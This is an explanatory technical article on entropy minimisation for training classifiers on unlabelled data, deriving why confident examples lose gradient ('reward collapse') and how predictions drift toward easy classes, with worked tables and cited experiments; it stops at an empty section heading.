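# Reward collapse and easy-class bias in self-training by entropy minimisation

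## What entropy minimisation is and why it has a trivial solution

Entropy minimisation trains a classifier on unlabelled data by making the model's own predictions more confident. After one training step, for example, the predicted probability that an image shows a cat might rise from 70% to 71%. The method often improves accuracy, and researchers have applied it to classifiers for two decades and, more recently, to language models. Its trivial solution is a model that gives every input the same answer with full confidence. Such a model scores as well on the training loss as one that is right every time, and training often drifts towards it. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (Ma, Li and Xiang, 2025) named two weaknesses of the method: reward collapse, in which confident examples stop contributing to learning, and easy-class bias, in which predictions pile up on classes that the model already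 predicts often.

### From raw scores to entropy

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

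Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ is its probability. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to both logits would leave them the same.

Entropy measures how uncertain such a set of probabilities is. For one prediction it is −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of log C when all C classes are equally likely. In natural logarithms, the prediction of 0.88 and 0.12 has an entropy of 0.37, compared with 0.69 for an even split.

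For a collection of N inputs there are two ways to use this formula, and much of the subject turns on the difference between them. Prediction entropy, written H(Y|X), is the average of the entropies of the individual predictions:

H(Y|X) = −(1/N) Σₓ Σₖ p(k|x) log p(k|x)

Marginal entropy, written H(Y), comes from averaging the predictions before taking the entropy:

H(Y) = −Σₖ p̄(k) log p̄(k), where p̄(k) = (1/N) Σₓ p(k|x)

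Prediction entropy, H(Y|X), is low when the model puts most of its probability on one class for each input. Marginal entropy is high when the model uses all the classes about equally across the whole collection. Entropy minimisation adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower H(Y|X). This requires no true labels, so the method works on unlabelled data, but the model can also lower H(Y|X) by making wrong predictions with high confidence.

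Self-training is an older, related method that uses a hard confidence threshold. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes how a classifier trains on a small labelled set, assigns its top prediction as a pseudo-label to each unlabelled example whose score passes the threshold, adds those examples to the training set and trains again. Entropy minimisation has no threshold but is similar, because raising confidence in the current top class amounts to treating that class as probably correct.

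### How labels anchored the original method

*Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) begins with a reason to doubt that a model can learn from its own confidence on unlabelled examples. Standard training maximises the log-likelihood of the data. For a labelled example, this is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. For an unlabelled example, any class could be the true one, so the probabilities of all the classes are added before taking the logarithm. They always sum to one, so the logarithm is zero and the example has no effect on training. Unlabelled data can therefore help only if the modeller assumes some link between where the inputs lie and which classes they belong to.

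Grandvalet and Bengio assumed that the classes barely overlap. Earlier statistical work on particular distributions had shown that unlabelled examples are less informative the more the classes overlap, and H(Y|X) measures that overlap. If two clouds of points have a gap between them but the decision boundary, the line where the model switches from one class to the other, cuts through the edge of one cloud, the model is unsure about points near the line. Making those predictions surer moves the line into the gap. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) calls the premise the cluster assumption, meaning that points in the same cluster share a class, so the boundary belongs where data are sparse.

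The resulting criterion, which training maximises, has two parts:

C = Σ (labelled examples) log p(true class | x) − λ Σ (unlabelled examples) H(x)

H(x) is the entropy of the prediction for input x, and the weight λ sets how much the unlabelled data count. When λ is one, this is the criterion that self-training optimises. Grandvalet and Bengio expected smaller values of λ to work better, because they limit the damage when the assumption is wrong. They also suggested raising λ slowly during training to avoid poor local solutions.

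Their main test used artificial data with 50 input dimensions. Each of two classes formed a Gaussian cloud, and they varied the distance between the clouds so that the best possible classifier would have an error rate between 1% and 20%. The training sets held 50, 100 or 200 labelled examples and between one and 100 times as many unlabelled ones. Together, these choices gave 75 set-ups, each with ten random samples. Averaged over all of them, logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) had an error rate of 14.1% with the entropy term and 14.9% when trained on the labelled examples alone. With every label known, the error rate was 10.4%. The entropy term therefore achieved less than a fifth of the error reduction that came from knowing every label.

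The gain varied widely around that average and was larger where the clouds stood well apart, as the assumption predicts. In one setting with 50 labelled examples and a best possible error of 5%, increasing the number of unlabelled examples from 50 to 1,500 reduced the error from 10.8% to 8.3%. The benefit was slight on real photographs. Grandvalet and Bengio took 375 pictures of faces showing seven expressions and gave the classifier labels for a tenth of them. Adding the entropy term reduced the error from 53.6% to 52.0%, a difference about the size of the margins of error.

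Another of their experiments deliberately broke the assumption. The inputs still formed two clouds, but the label now depended on which of two coordinates was larger, so the true boundary ran through the middle of both clouds and moving the learned boundary into the gap between them was a mistake. A rival method, which fitted one Gaussian to each cloud, got steadily worse as unlabelled data was added. The entropy method did about as well as training on the labels alone, because cross-validation, which tests settings on held-back labelled examples, had selected values of λ close to zero. In a companion working paper, Grandvalet and Bengio describe this outcome as a solution that discards the unlabelled examples.

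The labels let cross-validation switch off the entropy term when it would have done harm, and they also ruled out the constant answer as an optimum. If a model assigns probability one to "cat" for every input, a single labelled dog adds log 0, or minus infinity, to the log-likelihood, and no reduction in entropy can make up for that.

### Zero loss without labels

Without its labelled part, the criterion is just the entropy. The table shows four imaginary classifiers applied to four photographs, two of cats and two of dogs. It gives the probability of "cat" that each classifier assigns to each photograph, and the two entropies calculated from these probabilities.

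| Classifier | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Prediction entropy | Marginal entropy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 4 of 4 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 of 4 |
| Right but hesitant | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 4 of 4 |

The perfect, constant and swapped classifiers all have a prediction entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. There are sixteen ways to assign four photographs to two classes with full confidence, and all of them have zero loss, though only one is correct. The hesitant classifier gets all four photographs right but has the worst loss in the table. Marginal entropy doesn't distinguish the perfect classifier from the swapped one, but it distinguishes both from the constant one, which is why some remedies add a balance term, a part of the loss that favours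 using all classes.

*A survey on Semi-, Self- and Unsupervised Learning for Image Classification* (2020) had already stated that predictions degenerate to a trivial minimum when entropy is the only loss. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) adds a bound for batches in which every input already has the same top class. The average probability of that class is then at least exp(−L), where L is the batch's prediction entropy. This follows because the entropy of a prediction is never smaller than minus the logarithm of its largest probability, so low entropy requires a high top probability. At L = 0.1 the shared class must have an average probability of at least 90%, and at L = 0.01 at least 99%. The bound does not apply when inputs have different top classes, because such a batch can reach low entropy without concentrating probability on one class.

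There are other shortcuts besides the constant answer. *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can inflate its logits. Doubling the logits in the earlier example from 2 and 0 to 4 and 0 cuts the entropy from 0.37 to 0.09 without changing the answer. A flexible network can also bend its boundary around individual training points, as *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) reports from a synthetic example. Grandvalet and Bengio had already recognised that risk and added a penalty on abrupt changes between data points.

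Entropy can be a poor guide to accuracy even well short of these extremes. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, an entropy-based method, five times on the same kind of blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropies all fell between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%.

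The method is useful only because it starts from a model that already gets most inputs right. Most of the top classes it sharpens are then correct, so small steps may improve the model before further steps harm it. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found in *The Entropy Enigma* that the accuracy of image classifiers rises over a few steps and falls after many.

### Where researchers use the loss

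In semi-supervised learning, the setting Grandvalet and Bengio studied, a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and entropy is added to the ordinary loss. In domain adaptation, the labels come from one kind of data and the model must work on another. For example, a network might learn to mark out roads and cars in scenes from a computer game, then adapt to unlabelled photographs of real streets. In test-time adaptation, a trained model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it meets in use. Tent, the best-known method, uses entropy as its only loss. In label-free reinforcement learning, a language model trains on a reward computed from its own output, such as agreement with the majority of its answers or low entropy over its words. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) note in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* that this risks reinforcing the model's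 own errors.

The settings differ most in which labels, if any, remain to anchor the model. Semi-supervised learning keeps labels from the task itself, and domain adaptation keeps labels from a related one. Test-time adaptation and label-free reinforcement learning usually have none, so they rely on what the model has already learned, which can be enough for a while. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which entropy minimisation alone was surprisingly effective for reasoning.

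### Three failures that are easy to confuse

Reward collapse concerns a single example. Ma and colleagues define "reward" as the negative derivative of the loss with respect to a logit, which measures how strongly the example pushes that logit up at the next training step. The reward fades to zero as the top probability approaches one. A photograph that the model classifies with 99.9% confidence therefore hardly affects training, while photographs with less certain predictions have most of the influence. Ma and colleagues consider this a defect because they regard confident predictions as more reliable. A vanishing reward doesn't necessarily mean that the predictions are wrong, since it also occurs when a classifier is confident and correct on every input.

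Easy-class bias, in which the model predicts some classes too often and others too rarely, is visible only across many inputs. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) calls it prediction bias and traces it to the change in the data, before any adaptation begins. In their test, a standard image classifier labelled 25.5% of photographs with heavy artificial fog "geyser", although only 0.2% showed geysers.

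Constant-answer collapse is the end state in which a model assigns all or nearly all examples to one class. After entropy minimisation on the foggy photographs, 99.3% of predictions were "geyser". Bias does not always lead to collapse. When Nielen and colleagues moved a tumour classifier from one hospital's tissue images to another's, it labelled 62.8% of the new images normal, although 49.8% were, and entropy minimisation reduced the share to 52.4%. But if a model does reach the constant answer with full confidence, this loss cannot change it. Reward collapse is complete because every top probability is one, so no example produces a gradient on any logit.

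Papers on test-time adaptation usually call constant-answer collapse "model collapse". In work on generative models, that term means the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models, and in *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of it. "Reward collapse" also has an unrelated meaning in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023), where it refers to a fault in reward models trained on human rankings of answers.

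## How the push from one example changes with its confidence

Ma and colleagues define the reward as the push of one example on a logit. A positive reward raises the logit at the next training step, and a negative one lowers it. For entropy minimisation, the reward depends only on the predicted probabilities.

### The reward on each logit

Raising one logit raises the probability of its own class and lowers all the others. The derivatives of softmax describe this exactly:

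∂pᵢ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and ∂pⱼ/∂zᵢ = −pᵢpⱼ for every other class j

If H is the entropy of the prediction, its derivative with respect to pⱼ is −(log pⱼ + 1). The chain rule multiplies the two kinds of derivative and adds up the results over all classes:

∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ(log pᵢ + 1) + pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ(log pⱼ + 1)

Because the probabilities sum to one, the sum on the right equals 1 − H. The ones then cancel, and reversing the sign gives the reward:

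reward on logit i = pᵢ(log pᵢ + H)

An example pushes a class up when the bracket is positive, which happens when pᵢ is greater than e^(−H), and pushes it down when pᵢ is below that threshold. The top class is never below the threshold, because entropy is never smaller than minus the logarithm of the largest probability. An example therefore never pushes its top class down, even when that class is wrong. Two classes can rise together. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the threshold is 0.39, and the top two classes each get a reward of +0.068 while the third gets −0.135. The rewards on all the logits of one example always sum to zero.

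With two classes, the formula simplifies to a reward of z·p(1 − p) on the leading logit and −z·p(1 − p) on the other, where p is the top probability and z is the gap between the two logits. The table compares this with the push from a pseudo-label, which is 1 − p because training on a pseudo-label minimises −log p for the top class.

| Top probability | Logit gap | Push from entropy | Push from pseudo-label |
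|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.097 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.178 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 0.824 | 1.54 | 0.224 | 0.176 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.198 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.045 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The push from entropy is zero at an even split, peaks near 82% confidence and then falls. About 32 photographs at 99.9% confidence have the same total push as one at 82%.

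The pseudo-label push also fades near certainty, and it is smaller than the entropy push above about 78%. Unlike the entropy push, it is strongest when the prediction is close to 50%. Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, considered this undesirable because the network then learns most from the examples where its answer is least reliable. They also pointed out that the entropy push peaks at 0.82 and vanishes near one, four years before Ma and colleagues named the effect. *DomainAdaptor* (2023) likewise notes that highly confident samples contribute little to the weight updates.

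The push peaks at 82% confidence only when there are two classes. With C classes, and with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other C − 1, the push on the top logit is p(1 − p) log[(C − 1)p/(1 − p)]. This peaks near 67% for ten classes and near 57% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection that researchers use for most tests of these methods. With 1,000 classes, the push also falls more steeply after its peak, and at 99.9% it is less than a hundredth of the maximum.

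### Two parts that cancel near certainty

Ma and colleagues explain the fading by splitting the entropy into two parts. The logarithm of a softmax probability is log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and putting this into the entropy formula gives:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The first part, which Ma and colleagues call the cluster aggregation driving factor, is the negative of the probability-weighted average logit. Training lowers it mainly by raising the logits of the leading classes. The second part, which they call the gradient mitigation calibrator, is the log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation to the largest logit. Training lowers it by reducing every logit, especially that of the most likely class.

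The first part, T, gives logit i a reward of pᵢ(T + zᵢ + 1), and the second part gives it −pᵢ. These add up to pᵢ(zᵢ + T), which is the earlier formula in another form. A logit rises if it is above the probability-weighted average of the logits and falls if it is below.

For a prediction with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the two parts of the entropy are −1.5752 and 2.4076, which add up to 0.8324.

| Class | Logit | Probability | Reward from first part | Reward from second part | Total reward |
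|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.665 | +0.948 | −0.665 | +0.283 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | +0.104 | −0.245 | −0.141 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | −0.052 | −0.090 | −0.142 |

The first part alone would raise both class A and class B. The second part turns B's small gain into a loss and cuts A's gain by about two thirds.

As the prediction becomes more certain, the second part cancels nearly all of the first. For a two-class prediction at 99.9%, the first part gives the leading logit a reward of 1.006 and the second gives −0.999, which leaves 0.007. Reward collapse therefore comes from this cancellation, while the first part's push towards the leading class stays close to one.

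The second part also restrains rapid logit growth, according to Ma and colleagues. Adding 5 to every logit changes no prediction, but it lowers the first part by 5 and raises the second by 5. Training that minimised only the first part could therefore reduce the loss forever by raising all the logits together.

### Why one paper finds too much influence and another too little

An earlier paper seems to contradict all this. Chen, Xue and Cai (2019), in *Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation with Maximum Squares Loss*, studied networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene and adapt from computer-game images to real photographs. The complaint in that paper was that entropy minimisation gives confident pixels far too much influence. For two classes, they calculated the gradient as:

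|dH/dp| = |log p − log(1 − p)|

The gradient grows without limit as p approaches one. They concluded that each pixel of an easy class, such as road, would produce a much larger gradient than each pixel of a difficult class, and they named the problem "probability imbalance". Scheck, Perez Grassi and Hirtz (2020) repeated in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation from Synthetic to Real Images for Anchorless Object Detection* that the gradient grows almost linearly up to a probability of about 0.85 and then tends to infinity.

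Both calculations are correct, but Chen and colleagues differentiated the entropy with respect to the probability, whereas Ma and colleagues differentiated it with respect to the logit. Chen and colleagues' gradient, log p − log(1 − p), is the logit gap, which is already listed in the second column of the first table. It is 1.39 at a probability of 0.8 and 6.91 at 0.999. Multiplying this gradient by p(1 − p), the rate at which softmax turns a change in the logit into a change in the probability, gives the push on the logit. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 at a probability of 0.8 and 0.001 at 0.999.

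The factor is small because probabilities near one change little when the logits change. Raising a probability from 50% to 50.9% takes a change of 0.036 in the logit gap, while the same increase from 99% to 99.9% takes a change of 2.3. A small rise in probability near certainty would reduce the entropy a great deal relative to its size, but the network must change its logits a lot to produce that rise. As the gap z widens, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−z), faster than z grows, so their product goes to zero.

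The network computes probabilities from logits, so the derivative that matters for training is the one with respect to the logit, and it never becomes infinite. Chen and colleagues were still partly right, because the push does grow with confidence between 50% and 82%. A pixel at 80% gets more than twice the push of a pixel at 60%. They also found that the classes the network recognised best covered the most pixels. An easy class can therefore dominate because it has more pixels, even when the push from each one is small. For example, a thousand road pixels at 99% have a combined push of about 45, compared with 22 for a hundred pixels at 80%.

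Chen and colleagues' experimental result also holds after the correction. They trained an image classifier on product photographs from Amazon, then adapted it to webcam pictures using either entropy or their replacement for it, the maximum squares loss. They measured accuracy separately on the 30% of test images that the original model was most confident about and the 30% it was least confident about. Both losses gave the same accuracy on the confident group, but the maximum squares loss did much better on the uncertain group. The logit calculation offers a possible explanation. For two classes, the maximum squares loss gives about the same push as entropy at 60% confidence but less than half as much at 99%, so it shifts the balance towards uncertain examples. However, they also gave their loss ten times the weight they gave to entropy, so the way the push changes with confidence may not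 explain the whole difference.

Chen and colleagues improved results by reducing the relative weight of confident examples, but Ma and colleagues want to increase it. The settings may explain part of this disagreement, because domain adaptation has labelled examples, which limit the damage from uncertain guesses, and test-time adaptation has none.

### From the logits to the parameters

The push on the logits still has to pass through the rest of the network. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *STAG*, give the simplest case, the final layer. This layer computes each logit by multiplying a list of features, which the earlier layers extract from the image, by a list of weights for that class. The gradient on those weights is:

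gradient on the weights of the top class = −p(log p + H) × h

Here p is the top probability and h is the list of features. The reward formula appears again with its sign reversed, because a gradient points in the direction of increase. If two photographs have features of the same overall size, the one at 99.9% confidence moves these weights about 1/32 as far as the one at 82%.

Features vary in size, though, and in a deep network the same push can produce a large gradient for one photograph and a small one for another. Test-time adaptation often leaves the final layer alone and adjusts only the scaling and shifting of signals in earlier layers, so the push must pass back through more layers to reach the parameters being updated. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) compares the entropy of test images with the size of their gradients on the parameters. Discarding high-entropy images removes some of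 the large gradients, but some low-entropy images also have large gradients and can still cause large updates.

It is less clear whether those large gradients do harm. *Adapt in the Wild* treats them as a danger and tries to make the model insensitive to them. Nielen and colleagues tested this idea by measuring each image's gradient on the unadapted model, sorting the images by gradient size, and adapting the model on different portions of them. Removing the images with the largest gradients did not prevent collapse where it normally occurred, and including them did no damage where adaptation normally worked. They concluded that the large gradients seen before a collapse result from the model's drift rather than cause it.

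The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also matters. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales its steps according to the recent size of the gradients. This can compensate for gradients shrinking across all examples, but not for the imbalance between confident and uncertain examples in the same batch.

### Whether the fading is a fault

Ma and colleagues' argument against reward collapse depends on confident predictions being more reliable. If a two-class model's confidence is accurate, it gets 176 of every 1,000 predictions wrong at 82.4% confidence, and one of every 1,000 wrong at 99.9%. Yet under entropy minimisation, each prediction at 82.4% gives 32 times as much push as one at 99.9%. Mummadi and colleagues add that this problem worsens over time. Late in adaptation, most predictions are already well above 82%, so the relatively uncertain ones dominate the updates.

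Chen and colleagues have some evidence for the premise that confidence goes with accuracy. In their street scenes, the network's average probability for a class rose almost in line with how well it marked out that class. These are averages over whole classes, so the network could still make confident mistakes on individual pixels.

The push also fades in ordinary training with true labels. There, the push on the correct logit is one minus its probability, so an example that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence has little further effect. This does no harm because the uncertain examples, which then have more influence, have correct labels. In self-training, those examples have only the model's guesses as labels. The objection is therefore strongest when it concerns which examples gain influence as the confident ones lose it.

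In slides about their paper, Ma and colleagues describe the drawback as a limit on further gains from examples the model has already learned. Raising the confidence of a correct prediction from 99.9% to 99.99% leaves it correct, so the update helps only if it also moves predictions for other, less certain photographs towards their true classes. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every photograph.

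A confident example also regains influence if its confidence starts to fall. If updates from other photographs lower a prediction from 99.9% to 90%, its push grows nearly thirtyfold, from 0.007 to 0.198, and works against any further decline.

The main argument for letting the push fade as confidence rises is that it makes confident errors easier to correct. No example pushes its own top class down, so only updates from other photographs can correct one that the model has misclassified. At 99.9% confidence, the misclassified photograph's own push against that correction is 0.007. Mummadi and colleagues designed a loss whose push is always one, which would make this opposing push about 145 times as strong.

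Losses that keep pushing on examples the model is already confident about also encourage overconfidence. The loss of Mummadi and colleagues can fall without limit as the logits grow, a problem they call "logit explosion". They prevented this by freezing the top layers of the network, but they still expected that predictions might become overconfident.

They compared a steady push with entropy on ImageNet photographs with severe artificial corruption, using a balance term and frozen top layers in both cases. After five passes through the data, accuracy under heavy noise was 41.4% with the steady push and 34.0% with entropy. For photographs with altered contrast, it was 51.0% with the steady push and 24.1% with entropy. Entropy was slightly ahead, at 69.0% to 68.3%, for photographs with altered brightness, which the original model already handled fairly well. The confidence term had a weight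 of 0.025 with the steady push and 1 with entropy, so the balance term had much more relative influence with the steady push, which may account for some of the gain.

On clean photographs, where there was nothing to adapt to, the steady push reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Entropy minimisation reduced it by less. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that this is because most predictions on clean photographs are highly confident, so reward collapse leaves little gradient to change the network.

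Ma and colleagues ran a more direct test by dropping the second part of the entropy, which cancels the push near certainty. They used the same kind of corrupted photographs, with 15 types of corruption, and tested both ResNet50, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. Each network adapted to the 15 types either separately or in sequence.

| Network | Corruptions | Accuracy with full entropy | Accuracy with first part only |
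|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separately | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| ResNet50 | In sequence | 31.2% | 36.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Separately | 53.1% | 48.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | In sequence | 58.6% | 63.0% |

Dropping the second part helped in three cases out of four. In the fourth, large gains and losses offset each other in the average. Accuracy rose from 34.2% to 46.1% on photographs with zoom blur but fell from 59.5% to 33.0% on those with elastic distortion. The test also removed the restraint on logit growth, so it can't isolate the effect of the fading.

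Another experiment by Ma and colleagues fits less well with the view that confident examples simply need more influence. They gave the second part, the penalty, an adjustable weight, where 1 is ordinary entropy, and searched for the best value between 0 and 2. They also adjusted a temperature, a number that softens the probabilities in the first part and, when it is above 1, shifts reward towards confident examples. The search covered six combinations of method and network, each with separate and sequential corruptions, for twelve cases in total. The best temperature was above 1 in eight cases, which supports their argument, but the best penalty weight was above 1 in nine. With a weight of 1.8, the best value for ViT-B/16 on separate corruptions, a nearly certain prediction gets a push of about −0.8, so training makes it less confident. Ma and colleagues explain that a heavier penalty helps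 reject confident errors when a model is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy.

Restoring the lost influence can also sharply reduce accuracy. While developing their remedy, AdaDEM, Ma and colleagues tried dividing each example's contribution by the size of its entropy push. This variant scored 2.2% at a learning rate of 0.025, where plain entropy minimisation reached its best accuracy of 53.1%. They attribute the failure to the penalty distorting the measure of each example's contribution. A simpler explanation is that the entropy push is almost zero for nearly certain examples, so dividing by it gives those examples very large weights.

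These results suggest that reward collapse is harmful when confidence is a good guide to accuracy and protective when it isn't. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that how useful it is for a loss to keep its gradient at high confidence depends on how reliable the confidence signal is. Ma and colleagues found that the best temperature rose with the original model's average confidence on the new data, so more confident models did better with more weight on their most confident predictions. But they searched for the best settings using the true labels of about a fifth of the test images, and such labels aren't available for checking confidence when a model adapts in use.

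## How a small lead for an easy class grows

Entropy minimisation computes each photograph's loss from its own prediction alone. Photographs still affect each other because the model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update that makes one prediction more confident also changes others. Some updates follow a shared direction, which moves many predictions towards the same class. If the pushes along that direction don't cancel out, all the predictions move towards the class with the stronger total push.

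Ma and colleagues attribute easy-class bias to the first part of the entropy, which gives the most reward to the most probable classes. But this reward favours each example's own top class, so a correctly classified dog still pushes the model towards "dog". Predictions for a whole collection can drift towards "cat" only if they also depend on shared parameters.

### One bias shared by all photographs

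In the simplest case, a model has one adjustable parameter, a bias b that it adds to the "cat" logit of every photograph. A photograph's score is its "cat" logit minus its "dog" logit, so a positive score means "cat". Half the photographs are easy cats with a score of +1.5, and half are hard dogs with a score of −0.5. The model classifies all of them correctly at the start.

Under the reward formula for two classes, each cat pushes b up by 0.224 and each dog pushes it down by 0.118, so b rises. The table shows how these pushes change as b rises.

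| b | Cat score | Dog score | Push from each cat | Push from each dog | Prediction entropy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.224 | −0.118 | 0.57 | All |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | −0.25 | +0.221 | −0.062 | 0.55 | All |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | +0.210 | 0 | 0.53 | Cats; dogs tied |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +0.175 | +0.118 | 0.47 | Cats only |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | +0.100 | +0.224 | 0.30 | Cats only |
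| 4 | 5.5 | 3.5 | +0.022 | +0.100 | 0.08 | Cats only |

As b rises, the model becomes less certain about the dog examples, and they push b down less strongly. Once b passes 0.5, the model labels them "cat" and they push b up too. By b = 2, they push it up more strongly than the cat examples, whose effect has faded. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the loss improves at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 on the average loss, b would take about 65 steps to reach 0.5.

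### When the pushes balance

The pushes cancel at b = −0.5, where the cats score +1 and the dogs −1. Perfect symmetry would keep b there, but the balance is unstable. If b is slightly too high, the model is a little more confident about the cats than about the dogs. Between 50% and 82% confidence, the push grows with confidence, so the push from the cats is stronger and moves b further from −0.5. At the same learning rate, the deviation doubles about every 66 steps.

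Random sampling is enough to give one class a small lead. A batch of 64 photographs, drawn from equal numbers of cats and dogs, will often contain 36 of one and 28 of the other. The update then favours the more numerous class, so the model starts the next batch with a bias towards it.

More confident predictions can make the balance stable. Suppose the cats score +3 and the dogs −3, about 95% confidence for both. If b rises by 0.1, each cat's push falls to 0.128 and each dog's grows to 0.143, so b falls back. The push peaks at a score of about 1.54 in either direction, or 82% confidence. With equal numbers in each class, the balance is therefore stable only if the two classes' scores are more than about 3.1 apart. In the table they were only 2 apart. Reward collapse thus helps to prevent easy-class bias when the classes are well separated.

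The bias doesn't always shift in favour of the easier class. If the cats scored +4 and the dogs −0.5, each cat would push b up by 0.071 and each dog would push it down by 0.118. The bias would fall until the scores were +2.25 and −2.25, with every photograph still classified correctly. An easy class has the greatest advantage when the model is about 82% confident on its examples and the other class's examples are close to the decision boundary.

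Real networks can also lower the entropy by spreading the scores apart. If the model in the table could adjust both the bias and a multiplier applied to all the original scores, its first step would move the dogs from −0.5 further into "dog", because the multiplier would outweigh the rising bias. Dogs that started at −0.1 would still move towards "cat". Whether adaptation helps or harms can therefore depend on how close to the boundary the harder class starts.

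*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) analyses a related two-class model, in which each class is a Gaussian cluster whose estimated centre changes during adaptation. If the predicted share of one class falls to zero, the two estimated clusters merge. Severe distribution shift and batches with little class variety raise the error rate, and collapse follows if the conditions for it last long enough.

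### How distribution shift creates the lead

Nielen and colleagues explain the initial lead by dividing a network into two parts. The first turns an image into features, and the second draws decision boundaries between the features of different classes. After ordinary training, each class forms a fairly compact cluster on its own side of a boundary. A new scanner or a different tissue stain can move these clusters and partly merge them, while the boundary stays where it was. Some tumour images then fall on the "normal" side before adaptation begins.

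Test-time adaptation usually leaves the decision boundary fixed and changes the features. Images with similar features receive similar gradients, so entropy minimisation moves them as a group. A group that contains both normal tissue and misclassified tumours moves further into the "normal" region. Tumours near the boundary follow, and the next update starts from a larger imbalance. *The Entropy Enigma*, by Press and colleagues, describes a later stage in which clusters first tighten near the original class centres and then drift away from them. Nielen and colleagues add that some clusters may already be mixed when adaptation starts.

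In their clearest medical example, they took the tumour classifier whose skew had shrunk after adaptation to one new hospital and adapted it to another. They tested the model before and after on the 20% of the new images held out from adaptation. Only 49.6% of these were normal, but the original model labelled 85.0% normal, so at least 70% of the tumours must have been on the wrong side of the boundary. After entropy minimisation, the model labelled every image normal.

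Predictions for the foggy photographs also began with a large skew, towards "geyser". Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes many scenes look like geysers. Photographs with moderate noise were a milder case, and the model's predictions were spread almost evenly across its 1,000 classes. "Christmas stocking", which made up 0.1% of the photographs, received 0.2% of the predictions before adaptation and 0.3% afterwards, and no other class had more.

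Nielen and colleagues conclude that skewed predictions are the root cause of collapse. As they would expect, the two cases that began with a large skew collapsed and the two that began with a smaller one did not. But severe shift also moves images closer to the boundary and merges the clusters, so these four cases can't show that the skew alone made the difference. Their stronger evidence is that the model no longer collapsed on any pair of hospitals when they reweighted examples by predicted class. This supports a causal role for the skew, although the skew may grow because the clusters have merged.

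Kang and Guo describe a similar process in vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each class. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike, which they call feature compression. In CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, heavy noise raised the average cosine similarity between image features from 0.79 to 0.92. A value of 1 would mean that all the features point the same way.

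They prove that enough compression gives a single class the lead on every image. Suppose that all the image features, scaled to length one, lie within a distance ε of one direction. Let ρ be the lead in similarity that the best-matching class has along that direction. Moving from this direction to any actual image can reduce the lead by at most 2ε, so if ρ is greater than 2ε, the same class comes first for every image. With K classes and a softmax temperature of τ, its average probability is at least:

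1 − (K − 1) exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

A small τ magnifies the remaining lead. With ten classes, a temperature of 0.01 and a remaining lead of 0.05, the bound is 94%.

The theorem describes the extreme that compression leads to, which the models had not reached before adaptation. On the corrupted photographs where CLIP later collapsed, its average accuracy began at 43.7%. The photographs came from ten equally common classes, so accuracy would have been 10% if CLIP had ranked the same class first for every image. In practice, one class has only a partial lead when entropy minimisation starts.

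Across 15 types of corruption, stronger compression correlated with a larger loss of accuracy before adaptation, at 0.91. But the absolute level of similarity does not reliably predict collapse across different models. EVA-CLIP, a variant of CLIP, collapsed even though its average similarity started at 0.70, lower than CLIP's value on clean photographs.

### Common classes and easily transferred classes

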